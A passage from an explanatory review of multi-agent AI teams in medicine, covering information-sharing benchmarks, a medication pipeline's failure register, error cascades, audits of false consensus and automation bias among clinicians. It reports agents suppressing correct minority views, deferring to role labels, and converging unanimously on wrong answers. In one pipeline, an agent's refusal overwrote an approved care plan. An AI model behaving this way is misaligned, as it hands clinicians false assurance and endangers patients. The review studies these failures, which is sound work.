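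| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Short protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Program discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the last row, the agents nearly always used the facts correctly once they were in the discussion, so the main failure was not sharing them. The gains are probably overstated, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% after ordinary discussion across all 65 tasks. These 18 tasks seem to have been unusually hard for it, or the set-up differed in some other way.

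Telling agents to share everything worked less well than having a program do it, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 46.7% on the three handmade tasks. Longer discussion did not solve the problem either. Accuracy was 23% after 15 rounds and 13% after 20, although the margins of error overlap. Larger groups may benefit less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, but the researchers had only five tasks for the larger size.

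For a designed team treating one patient, this is a reason to have a program copy every agent's medication list into the discussion. That is easy with ten products, but a full medical record may run to thousands of entries. If the program copied them all, the relevant fact would no longer be missing, but the agents would have to find it among the rest. HiddenBench gives each agent only a handful of facts, so it doesn't test how well models would do that.

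Another approach is to ask for facts selectively. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, added a controller that runs the discussion but never answers the question. After each message, every agent estimates the probability of each answer. The controller combines these estimates with measures of whether the last message added anything new. It then asks an agent, for example, to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a fact nobody has mentioned. It sends requests about disagreement to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's average, and requests for evidence to the agent that has contributed least.

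The system tries the possible requests in separate copies of the discussion before adding the chosen agent's message to the real one. It replaces the controller's choice if that choice would do much worse than the best alternative. A statistical guarantee limits how often the controller's proposals fall short by more than a set amount. But the guarantee applies to a score for the state of the discussion, and a discussion can score well and still reach the wrong answer.

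Across 12 models, average accuracy was 26% when agents took turns in a fixed order and 83% when the best controller managed the discussion. That controller was also the simplest, a set of fixed thresholds. With the best controller for each model, 11 of the 12 did at least as well as when they had all the facts and no discussion. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model from 2026, scored only 43% with fixed turns, but it reached 100% with a controller.

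Babu and colleagues probably tested the controllers on fewer tasks, because every score with a controller is a multiple of 1/45, while the other scores fit the full set of 65. That difference could not explain a gap of 57 points. A more serious limitation is that HiddenBench gives every agent a useful private fact, so asking the quietest agent nearly always helps. In a patient's care, the quietest agent might have the anticoagulant on its list, or it might have nothing useful. The gain was much smaller on a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, where the best controller scored 67% and fixed turns scored 50%.

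### A medication pipeline and its register of failures

Facts can also get lost in a pipeline, where agents pass work along instead of discussing it. The developers of a six-agent medication review system recorded in unusual detail what can go wrong.

One agent puts the patient's data into a standard form, a second retrieves medical evidence, and a third writes a care plan. A fourth checks the plan against regulatory rules, a fifth looks for reasons to disagree with it, and a sixth assembles the result. A pharmacist receives the plan with a green, yellow or red urgency rating. The developers ran the system 81 times on four invented patients in February and March 2026. By 29 March, their register had 31 entries.

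In one entry, the care-plan agent had the patient's social history, which covers matters such as smoking and alcohol. The reviewing agent had only a summary with "N/A" in that field, because the program that prepared the summary did not recognise the category. The reviewer was judging a plan based on facts it had never received. Neither language model had reasoned badly, and testing either one with a complete record would have missed the fault. The developers corrected the program.

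In another entry, the care-plan agent left out one of a patient's ten medicines. The patient was an invented 86-year-old with severe kidney disease and a urinary infection, whose medicines included warfarin and the heart drug digoxin. The pipeline caught the omission, so the main harm was delay. Revising the plan made four later agents repeat work, and the run took 41 minutes instead of the usual 11 to 13. But any revision can also introduce errors into parts that were already right. In another patient's case, a revised plan brought back five quotation errors of a kind that a program had already corrected.

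In the most striking case, the program that read the regulatory agent's report added a technical note about its own operation to the list of problems with the care plan. The next program treated the note as a clinical finding and ordered a revision. The care-plan agent had nothing to correct, so it returned a refusal, which the system saved over an approved plan of 91,479 characters. In a similar case, the agent wrote about the revision request instead of revising the plan. Its 6,080-character reply replaced a draft of about 67,000 characters, and all the later agents worked from that reply.

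A pharmacist would surely notice a care plan that consisted of a refusal, but the fourth example is harder to spot because it began with an improvement. The urgency rating depended largely on whether the reviewing agent disagreed with the plan. When the developers improved the care-plan agent, it wrote such a good plan for the 86-year-old that the reviewing agent found nothing to object to, and the system rated the case green. The patient was still taking two drugs with a small margin between an effective and a toxic dose, and the laboratory results were badly out of date.

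This comes close to an emergent failure in the strict sense. The plan was good and the reviewer was right to agree with it. The system then treated their agreement as a measure of the patient's risk, although agreement had never measured risk. The pharmacist had noticed the risk only because earlier plans were worse.

### What fixed checks fixed

The developers responded mainly by adding checks written as ordinary program code, which always gives the same output for the same input. One check lists all the patient's medicines, with the blood tests each one needs, before the care-plan agent starts. After they added it, the agent covered every medicine on its first attempt. Another check compares each revision with the previous draft and restores that draft if the revision is less than half as long. No revision in the recorded runs triggered this check, so the evidence that it works comes from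 reading the code.

To address the misleading green rating, the developers added a rule that reads the patient's record. If the patient takes warfarin or digoxin and the program finds a high drug effect or level, a symptom of toxicity or an interacting drug, the rating must be at least yellow. A stricter rule forces it to red. For an invented 82-year-old with signs of digoxin poisoning, the reviewing agent agreed with the plan in 37.5% of runs, but the rule still produced a red rating each time. Because the rule uses the record instead of another agent's text, an error earlier in the discussion cannot change its result, although an error in the record could.

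Fixed checks can fail too. The developers wrote a function to calculate patients' ages but did not connect it to the agents, which went on giving one patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in another. A check for the interaction between warfarin and a common antibiotic disappeared when somebody reorganised the code. The written specification has two definitions of the most serious category of warning, only one of which requires an interacting drug as well as a high level and symptoms. A program given the wrong definition will apply it consistently.

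By the end of March, the developers had closed 21 of the 31 entries, deferred three, rejected one and moved one to their general development plan. Five remained open. Two of those arose because the system could make only three searches for evidence per case. It used them on the most urgent questions and never looked up alternative antibiotics or the right antibiotic dose for the patient's kidney function.

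Two more open entries show how much the rating still depended on the reviewing agent. In one case, a patient was due for a higher dose although the laboratory results were 24 days old. The system rated the case red, but the rating was green when the developers calculated it without the reviewer's disagreement. The fifth gap is that the drug rule includes warfarin and digoxin but no opioids or sedatives such as benzodiazepines.

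The register is good evidence that these failures can happen and of how they move through a pipeline, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they happen. The developers looked for problems in four patients' cases, built checks for those problems, then tested the checks on the same four cases. A fifth patient's case might reveal different problems, and no outside group has reported repeating the work.

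### Measuring how far errors grow

*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) tries to measure how much errors grow in the software a primary-care clinic uses for scheduling, clinical notes, billing codes, bills and referrals. Regulators and clinics usually consider these tools less risky than those that advise on treatment, partly because they assess each tool separately.

The paper introduces the Cascade Amplification Factor (CAF), which is the error of a whole pipeline divided by the sum of its tools' separate errors. A CAF of 1 means that the errors add up. Below 1, some of them cancel out, and above 1, the pipeline produces more error than the sum.

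The simulation used 1,000 synthetic patients and repeated each scenario 100 times. With only two tools, for notes and billing codes, the CAF was 0.503 (interval 0.458 to 0.540), so about half of the error cancelled out. With five tools in a line, the CAF was 1.009 (0.925 to 1.099), practically the same as if the errors had simply added up. When the referral tool's output also fed back into scheduling, the CAF rose to 2.245 (2.032 to 2.486). The researchers had set 1.2 in advance as the level that would matter clinically.

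A loop has this effect because an error can go round more than once. A patient referred to the wrong clinic may get the wrong appointment, and the notes from that appointment may lead to another poor referral. In the simplest version, a fixed fraction f of the error returns on each pass, and the total is:

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

The formula simplifies the simulation but gives a sense of scale. An increase from 1.009 to 2.245 corresponds to an f of about 0.55, so just over half of the error comes back each time. With an f of 0.1, the total would grow by only 11%, which is below the researchers' threshold. The growth is therefore highly sensitive to the strength of the loop, which in a simulation depends on what the researchers build in.

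Some of the other assumptions come from real data: published estimates of a 2% increase in billed work, an 8-percentage-point shift towards higher-priced visit codes, and a 28% error rate in triage, which sorts patients by urgency. These figures describe individual tools, so they cannot establish how an error in one real tool changes the next. The narrow intervals reflect only variation between repeated runs and leave out uncertainty about the model itself. About 61% of the simulated harm in the full pipeline involved patients' care, mostly because patients did not get treatment they needed. That share also depends on how the model links an administrative error to a missed treatment.

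A simulation like this can show that accurate-looking tools could do more harm when connected in a loop. A clinic can use it to decide which connection to measure first, but not to predict that its own errors will more than double. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), which extends the same simulation, found that small disturbances repeated through the loop did more damage than a single large one. The first paper concludes that regulators should govern the loop as well as each tool, which is reasonable if real clinics turn out to have strong loops.

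*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team design and task. The tasks were outside medicine and included financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. In the "independent" teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them, much as a patient might follow the advice of several apps. In the "centralized" teams, an orchestrator checked the agents' work.

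The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. The factor was 7.8 for teams whose agents discussed the task directly and 5.1 for teams that combined discussion with an orchestrator. These factors estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, so a 17-fold increase does not mean 17 times as many wrong results.

The effect on results was much smaller. Single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks on average and independent teams in 37.0%, so the teams failed 1.18 times as often (63.0% versus 53.4%). For team designs in general, Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger factors did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

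The kind of task mattered more. On financial analysis, an orchestrated team scored 81% higher than a single agent because its agents could study company filings and news in parallel. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so some of the loss came from spending part of that budget on communication. A hospital that gave its team a larger computing budget might see a smaller loss.

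Dividing medical work among agents can also prevent errors. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave models batches of 5 to 80 tasks that involved finding information, extracting it or calculating doses. A single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with the smallest batch to 16.6% with the largest. Accuracy fell less, from 90.6% to 65.3%, when an orchestrator gave each task to its own agent. This is strong evidence against giving one agent too much to do. But each agent had a separate task, so one agent's mistake had little chance to affect another's work. A patient's medicines are harder to divide among agents, because the right dose of warfarin depends on what else the patient takes.

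## Discussion between agents as a source of correction and of new errors

When agents can't divide a patient's care into separate tasks, they are usually allowed to discuss the case, as specialists do at a tumour board. One agent may then notice what another has missed. It may also accept another agent's mistake, and their agreement will make the mistake look better supported. Good evidence shows that both happen, but several of the best-known results in favour of teams come from systems whose agents don't discuss anything with each other.

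### An audit of 14,400 cases

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, by Yinghao Zhu and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence against discussion. It introduces an auditing method called MedAgentAudit and tests six published designs for medical teams of agents. In a typical design, several agents analyse a case separately and comment on one another's analyses, and another agent combines their views into one answer.

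The teams answered multiple-choice questions from six collections, three of text and three of medical images. The text teams used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or the small Qwen3-8B. For the image teams, GLM-4.6V and a small Qwen3-VL model replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-8B. Every agent in a team used the same model, so the study compares several copies of a model working together with one copy working alone.

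Teams and single models were about equally accurate, averaging 73.3% and 73.7%. The published scores allow 144 comparisons between a team and a single model, each on about 100 questions. The team did better in 57, worse in 70 and equally well in 17. Many of the differences could be due to chance, but some were consistent. All six teams did worse than GPT-5.2 alone on questions about research abstracts (67–72% against 77%), and all six did better than Gemini 3 Flash alone on one set of radiology images (72–79% against 69%).

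To examine the discussions, the researchers collected 3,600 logs, each a complete record of a team's messages. GPT-5.2 described the errors in 720 of them, and two clinical experts sorted these descriptions into ten types of failure. Two experts then independently labelled another 360 logs and found no new types. Their labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

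An auditor agent running on Gemini 3 Flash then looked for the ten types in 14,400 cases, one for each team's attempt at each question:

| Type of failure | What the auditor counts | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Factual hallucination | An agent misreads the case or reports a finding that is not there | 16.63% |
| Neglected input | An agent answers without using the image or other material it needs | 4.59% |
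| Wrong specialists | The team's roles do not fit the question (only in teams that choose their own roles) | 22.71% |
| Missing specialist reasoning | An agent with a specialist role gives only general medical statements | 42.73% |
| Repetition of initial views | An agent restates a view without new evidence or correction | 98.42% |
| Unresolved conflict | Agents make incompatible claims about the same fact and carry on | 9.33% |
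| Suppressed minority | A minority has the right answer, but the team adopts the majority's wrong one | 5.11% |
| Authority bias | The deciding agent trusts a view because of the speaker's role or style | 28.76% |
| Neglected contradiction | The deciding agent accepts a shared answer although the reasons for it conflict | 5.48% |
| Self-contradiction | An agent changes its judgement between rounds without new information | 18.53% |

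The 98.42% figure is easy to misread because it counts a case if any agent repeats itself at any audited step, even when all the agents began with the right answer and repeating it does no harm. It is better evidence that, in these discussions, a second agent that agreed with the first usually had not checked the case again, though a doctor might assume it had.

Authority bias is more worrying, because only the prompt distinguishes an agent called "radiologist" from its colleagues. The auditor found this bias in 35.30% of the steps where an agent first combined the team's views, and in 68.75% of such steps in the third round. Longer discussion may not account for the whole increase, because several of the designs stop when the agents agree, and the cases that reach a third round are therefore likely to be the hard ones.

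The 5.11% figure for suppressed minorities is low partly because a correct minority has to exist before a team can suppress it. In the second and third rounds, the auditor found suppression in 17–19% of the steps where an agent combined views or decided. The auditor had no category for a correct minority persuading the others. The nearly equal accuracy suggests that teams gained about as many right answers as they lost.

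To check the auditor, doctors reviewed 400 steps: for each type of failure, 20 that it had flagged and 20 that it had not. Three doctors judged each step by majority vote. The auditor missed only six failures but raised 48 false alarms, about a quarter of the flags checked, so the higher rates in the table are probably somewhat too high. Its average F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.845, where 1 is perfect. The auditor was least reliable on hallucinations and missing specialist reasoning, which the doctors also found harder to agree on.

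### From a misread label to a unanimous wrong answer

One audited case began with a question about a pathology image. The first agent correctly chose option A, but in its explanation it mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and described the image as a view of an operation.

In the discussion, the other agents could have compared that description with the image, but they built on it instead and treated an operation that nobody had performed as part of the case. The team eventually agreed unanimously on option B, which was wrong.

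This is an emergent failure in the wide sense. The first agent made an error, but it had not affected the agent's answer, and the result would have been correct without the other agents. The unanimous vote would also have misled a doctor who took it as a sign of confidence.

Other cases went wrong when the team had to settle a disagreement. In a question about a brain scan, one agent noticed that the fluid-filled ventricles were enlarged, but two others called them normal and the team went with the majority. In a question about a pelvic scan, the deciding agent went against the majority, siding with one specialist over two others because that one had the title of radiologist. In another case, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the agent that summarised their views treated the conflict as a difference in terminology.

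Discussion could also work as intended. One question concerned a study of inserting breathing tubes in a helicopter, in which two of 30 attempts had put the tube into the oesophagus. A reviewing agent pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss the two misplacements, and asked whether the study had considered anything beyond successful placement. This changed the course of the discussion because the reviewer returned to the study's evidence rather than only commenting on its colleagues' opinions.

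### Recommendations that appear only in a team

The Pioneer's *AI teams in hospitals may turn risky, says study* describes a 2026 preprint by Aman Sharma, an AI researcher in California. Sharma analysed nearly 4,800 trials and about 97,000 AI interactions, using models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and one open-weights research model. In 30–56% of cases, teams of agents produced a clinical recommendation that was absent from the individual agents' answers. AI evaluators rated 70–87% of these additions as dangerous. Sharma also counted 74 critical drug-interaction events, including duplicate prescriptions of blood thinners and painkillers.

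If discussion creates dangerous advice this often, teams are much riskier than the accuracy scores in Zhu's study suggest. But the result depends heavily on the comparison with single agents. A language model's answers vary between runs, so a recommendation missing from one answer may appear in another without any discussion.

Suppose a model recommends a certain drug in 10% of its answers. If three agents each answer once, all three will omit the drug 73% of the time (0.9³). Sharma's trials averaged about 20 interactions. If each interaction had the same 10% chance of mentioning the drug, it would appear at least once in 88% of trials (1 − 0.9²⁰). So the drug would often count as new even though discussion did nothing to produce it. A fair comparison would let single agents answer as many times as the team's agents spoke and grade their recommendations by the same standard, since 70–87%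 means little without the rate for ordinary answers. The Pioneer mentions neither safeguard.

Sharma's use of AI evaluators adds more doubt. GPT-5 gave far too many interaction warnings for intensive-care patients, and doctors rejected a quarter of the flags from Zhu's auditor. Sharma's evaluators may have raised similar false alarms. They could also have missed errors if they had the same gaps in knowledge as the agents. Doctors could resolve much of this doubt by grading a random sample of the recommendations without knowing which came from teams.

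The drug-interaction events are easier to verify, because a reviewer can look them up, but they are also much rarer. Even if all 74 occurred in different trials, they would affect about 1.5% of trials, while multiplying the other two ranges gives a very rough estimate of 20–50% of cases with a dangerous addition. Either most of the dangerous additions did not involve drug interactions, or the evaluators' standard was loose.

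Teamwork between agents can plausibly produce duplicate prescriptions. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* describes an initial design in which each specialist agent wrote its own medication plan and the plans were then merged. This often produced unnecessary or redundant medicines, which increased the risk of conflicts. The researchers replaced this design with one that calls in specialists only for conflicts already found.

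### Reviewers from different companies

The best evidence that a team can make advice safer comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which studied an arrangement simpler than a discussion. It tested models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases, so the researchers could count both harmful recommendations and failures to recommend something important. These omissions made up 77% of the severe errors by the 31 models working alone.

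In each team, one model gave advice and one or two others revised it in turn, with instructions to reduce harm. The five best three-agent teams scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the five best single models (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 12.1), and 4.9 points higher than the five best pairs. The safety score gives more weight to severe errors, so the gain cannot be directly converted into a number of patients spared harm.

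This comparison favours the teams somewhat. The researchers analysed 176 set-ups, only 31 of which were single models, and the best five of a large group tend to beat the best five of a small one partly by luck. Their finding about diversity is more convincing because it does not depend on selecting the top scorers. They scored three-agent teams for diversity from 1 (the same model three times) to 3 (three models from three companies). Each one-point increase in diversity was associated with a safety score about five points higher.

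In the best team, Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, drafted the advice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro revised it, and then LiSA 1.0, a system that looks up clinical sources, revised it again. Llama 4 Scout had scored lowest of the single models on avoiding recommendations of doubtful value. That might be an advantage in a first draft, since a reviewer can delete a doubtful test more easily than think of a missing one, but this is speculation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger model may leave its reviewers less to correct.

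*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) supports the case for mixed teams in another specialty. It compared 12 single models with three councils, each made up of four models including a chair, on 100 written eye cases. It reports that the councils reasoned better and suggests that structured disagreement may be why.

### Gains that did not need discussion

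Other successful teams divide the work into steps, with each agent doing one step in sequence. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, built such a team for acute ischaemic stroke, in which a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. One agent summarises the case, and another follows four diagnostic steps based on stroke guidelines. The last must choose one of four answers: a clot-dissolving drug, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical treatment, or a diagnosis other than ischaemic stroke.

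The framework improved treatment choices for every model in the pooled cases, including smaller ones such as Baichuan-M1 and Qwen2.5. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 83.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 72.4% to 82.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Averaged over the models, the share of cases with invented facts fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%.

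These are large gains on real patients' records, but the agents never debated. The single models also had a harder task, because they answered in free text, which an automated grader had to interpret. When Yan and colleagues compared versions of the framework, the short guideline steps added 6.3 percentage points to treatment accuracy, the fixed list of answers added 3.8, and the summary added only 0.6. A single model with a good checklist might therefore achieve much of the same improvement. However, the fixed list lowered accuracy by 5.1 points when the task was to classify the cause of the stroke.

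The researchers also tested the system with 12 physicians, who chose the right treatment in 73.1% of cases without AI and 88.6% with advice from DeepSeek-R1. Less experienced doctors and those from other specialties benefited most. This is good evidence that the advice helped, but not that several agents give better advice than one, because the test compared AI with no AI.

The workload test by Klang and colleagues also involved no discussion between agents. With five tasks, GPT-4.1-mini was 96% accurate both alone and in a team coordinated by an orchestrator. With 80 tasks, it was 91.4% accurate in the team and 33.9% alone. The team probably did better because each agent had only one tool and did not have to find its task among 79 others.

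The other models were GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 70B, which dates from 2023. Working alone, Qwen3 and Llama 2 failed to give an answer in the required format on many of the large batches, so the pooled results may exaggerate how badly a current model would do. The tasks also had fixed answers and required no clinical judgement. Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* includes the researchers' warning that the gains are not automatic and that a poorly designed system can still fall short.

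PRISMATIC, the prescribing system by Ling and colleagues, comes closer to a discussion. One agent drafts a prescription. A second checks it for interactions, wrong doses and conflicts with the patient's conditions, while a third looks for untreated problems and duplicate drugs. A coordinating agent then accepts the draft or returns it to the first agent, which changes only the faulty part. In the paper's example of a man on warfarin, the check flags the ibuprofen in the first draft, and the final prescription has paracetamol instead.

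Ling and colleagues tested the system on hospital admission records and report significantly fewer drug conflicts than with single models, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their main safety measure is the share of prescriptions with no known drug interaction. One of the agents has the job of removing those interactions, so the result mainly shows that a dedicated check works. An ordinary interaction checker attached to a single model might do as well. A prescription with no interactions is also not always best, because doctors sometimes accept a minor interaction to give a patient a drug they need.

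### When one agent does as well as a team

To measure what discussion adds, researchers have to compare a team of agents with a single agent that gets the same instructions, so that only the discussion differs. *Lessons Learned* came close to this comparison. It had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Small 24B each plan treatment for four patients with several conditions. Each model answered directly, then as a single agent that first listed goals and conflicts, and then as a team that followed the same steps before calling in specialists.

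Listing the conflicts helped. One patient was a 67-year-old woman on warfarin whose doctor had prescribed an antibiotic that interacts with it. The direct answers left the interaction in place, while the single agents and the teams chose a different antibiotic. Overall, the single agents did as well as the teams.

Discussion improved some plans and worsened others, which the overall result does not show. For a 70-year-old man with kidney disease, high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, discussion removed the only interaction from DeepSeek-V3's plan and one of two from Mistral's, but added one to GPT-4o's plan, which had had none. The team did best with a man who needed urgent surgery two months after receiving a heart stent. Mistral's team earned 5.5 of 6 points for completeness on managing his anti-clotting drugs, compared with 3 for Mistral alone. The researchers also noticed that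 discussion occasionally introduced inaccurate details. Four patients are too few to show whether corrections or new errors are more common, and all four models are now old.

More recent studies have not shown a consistent benefit from using teams of agents. *Inter-Agent Information Sharing in Multi-Agent Medical Diagnosis* (Shao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnostic systems under controlled conditions and found that sharing information between agents changed some intermediate results but produced no statistically supported improvement in the final diagnosis. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), which included Gemini 3.5 Flash, found that dividing the work among agents helped in some cases and made little difference or did harm in others. It suggests that more capable models may make better use of complicated arrangements. If so, results from older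 models understate what teams can do.

Discussion also takes more computation and time. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a benchmark in which clinical agents gained 0.5–8.9% in accuracy, but none of the gains were statistically significant. The agents used 10–100 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took two to three times as long.

### What may separate good discussions from bad ones

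The most promising explanation is the choice of models. Agents that run on the same model share its gaps, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose three agents each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all three wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so a unanimous answer is wrong only 1.5% of the time. If they always make the same errors, a unanimous answer is wrong 20% of the time, the same as one agent's answer.

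Real teams fall somewhere in between. If the agents simply share one answer in a fraction s of cases, and err independently in the rest:

chance that a unanimous answer is wrong = [0.2s + 0.008(1 − s)] / [s + 0.52(1 − s)]

When s is one half, the chance is about 14%, which is much closer to a single agent's error rate than to the 1.5% a doctor might hope for. Even moderate shared error therefore removes most of the assurance that agreement seems to offer.

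Discussion can raise s further. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how agents that repeatedly see an unsupported claim may treat the repetition as evidence for it. Using models from different companies should lower s, which fits the results of Wu and colleagues, but s will not reach zero because companies train their models on much of the same text.

Independent first opinions should help, since an agent cannot copy answers it has not read. But they are not enough. Most of the designs in Zhu's audit began with separate analyses and still produced false consensus. The reviewers in *First, do NOHARM* read the earlier advice before responding, and they improved it. A different model and a clear instruction to look for harm may matter more than a separate start. First opinions are still worth keeping because they show a doctor whether a unanimous team disagreed at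 first.

Agents also need access to the original evidence and a reason to look at it again. The team that accepted the imaginary operation failed at this step. Reference material can help too. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested whether models could spot warning signs that a headache has a serious cause. With every model, teams scored highest when their prompts included clinical guidelines. Teams without the guidelines did not always beat a single model that had them.

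*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports invented content in 8–15% of single models' outputs, and almost none when agents checked one another and could retrieve reference material. Those experiments used synthetic or carefully selected cases, and because checking and retrieval were combined, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from retrieval. Access to sources also does not solve the problem of facts that a participant knows but never shares in the discussion.

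Teams also differ in how they settle disagreements. A majority vote fails when most of the agents share a mistake, and deferring to a specialist doesn't help if that agent has no expertise beyond its label. Zhu and colleagues recommend that teams show clinicians the vote, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradiction, so that a person can judge the evidence.

Suppose the heart clinic's agent did mention that the man with the pillbox takes apixaban, and objected to sertraline, but the other two agents still favoured it. If the agents voted, they would recommend sertraline, and their summary could omit the objection. Checking the record would confirm that he takes apixaban but would not settle the question, because doctors sometimes prescribe the two drugs together and watch for bleeding. Someone has to weigh his depression against that risk, and a doctor can do so only if the summary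 includes the objection.

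## Clinicians and patients as links between AI systems

A doctor who reads the objection to sertraline can act on it. Patients also pass information from one service to the next, and a pharmacist or nurse is usually the last to handle a medicine. Any of these people can stop a dangerous combination, but they can also contribute to one by leaving out a fact or assuming that someone else has checked.

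### The patient as messenger

When AI agents are separate, one agent's advice can reach another only if the patient passes it on. Researchers at the University of Oxford measured how much gets lost when people describe a medical problem to a chatbot. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that they wrote scenarios about 10 conditions and gave them directly to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then randomly assigned volunteers to work through scenarios using one of the models or another method, usually a search engine. The volunteers had to identify the problem and say what they would do about it.

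*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in the study of 1,298 participants, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. About 44% of these users chose the right action, such as calling a doctor, compared with 56% for the models alone. People who used search engines and other methods did better than the chatbot users at identifying the condition, succeeding more than 40% of the time.

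Information was lost in both directions between the volunteers and the models. Volunteers tended to give details a few at a time, and the models often answered before receiving all the relevant ones. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, both mentioning a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and the model correctly advised emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Some volunteers also ignored correct diagnoses.

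The volunteers were acting out a written case, and a person in real pain might try harder or think less clearly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the problem was not a lack of medical knowledge, so adding more knowledge alone would not fix it. Doctors address it by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

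The man with the pillbox faces a harder version of the volunteers' task. To protect himself, he would have to tell the mental-health agent what the wellness app recommended in March, and "something herbal" might get a different answer from "St John's wort". He also can't pass on a warning he never received. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that an answer can describe a medicine's benefits correctly but leave out a dangerous interaction, and the patient can't tell from the answer that anything is missing.

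Patients can also talk an agent out of good advice. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical chatbots on simulated users, describes failures in which the chatbot first correctly told the user to get more urgent care, and the user then played down the symptom without adding any clinical information.

Often no clinician has yet seen the problem at this stage. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Still, only the patient is present in every conversation. If the man photographed every packet in his kitchen and bathroom and showed the picture to each agent, he would give them nearly all the information they lacked. But he would need a reason to do it, and patients often don't think a supplement is worth mentioning.

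### Doctors who approve an agent's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The bias matters here because a doctor who is supposed to catch an agent's errors usually reads the agent's answer before finishing their own assessment.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

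| | Advice without inserted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the unadjusted fall in correct first choices there was about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

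The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is much worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study that did include that comparison. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about patients in 10 past intensive-care cases. Compared with working without AI, they did 53–67% better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones.

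The fall could exceed 100% because the measure was how much more concern participants showed for real emergencies than for other patients. A fall of 100% would mean that both groups got the same ratings. A larger fall meant that the nurses worried more about the other patients than about the real emergencies, in cases that they had handled easily on their own. They did not reliably notice which predictions were wrong.

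Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

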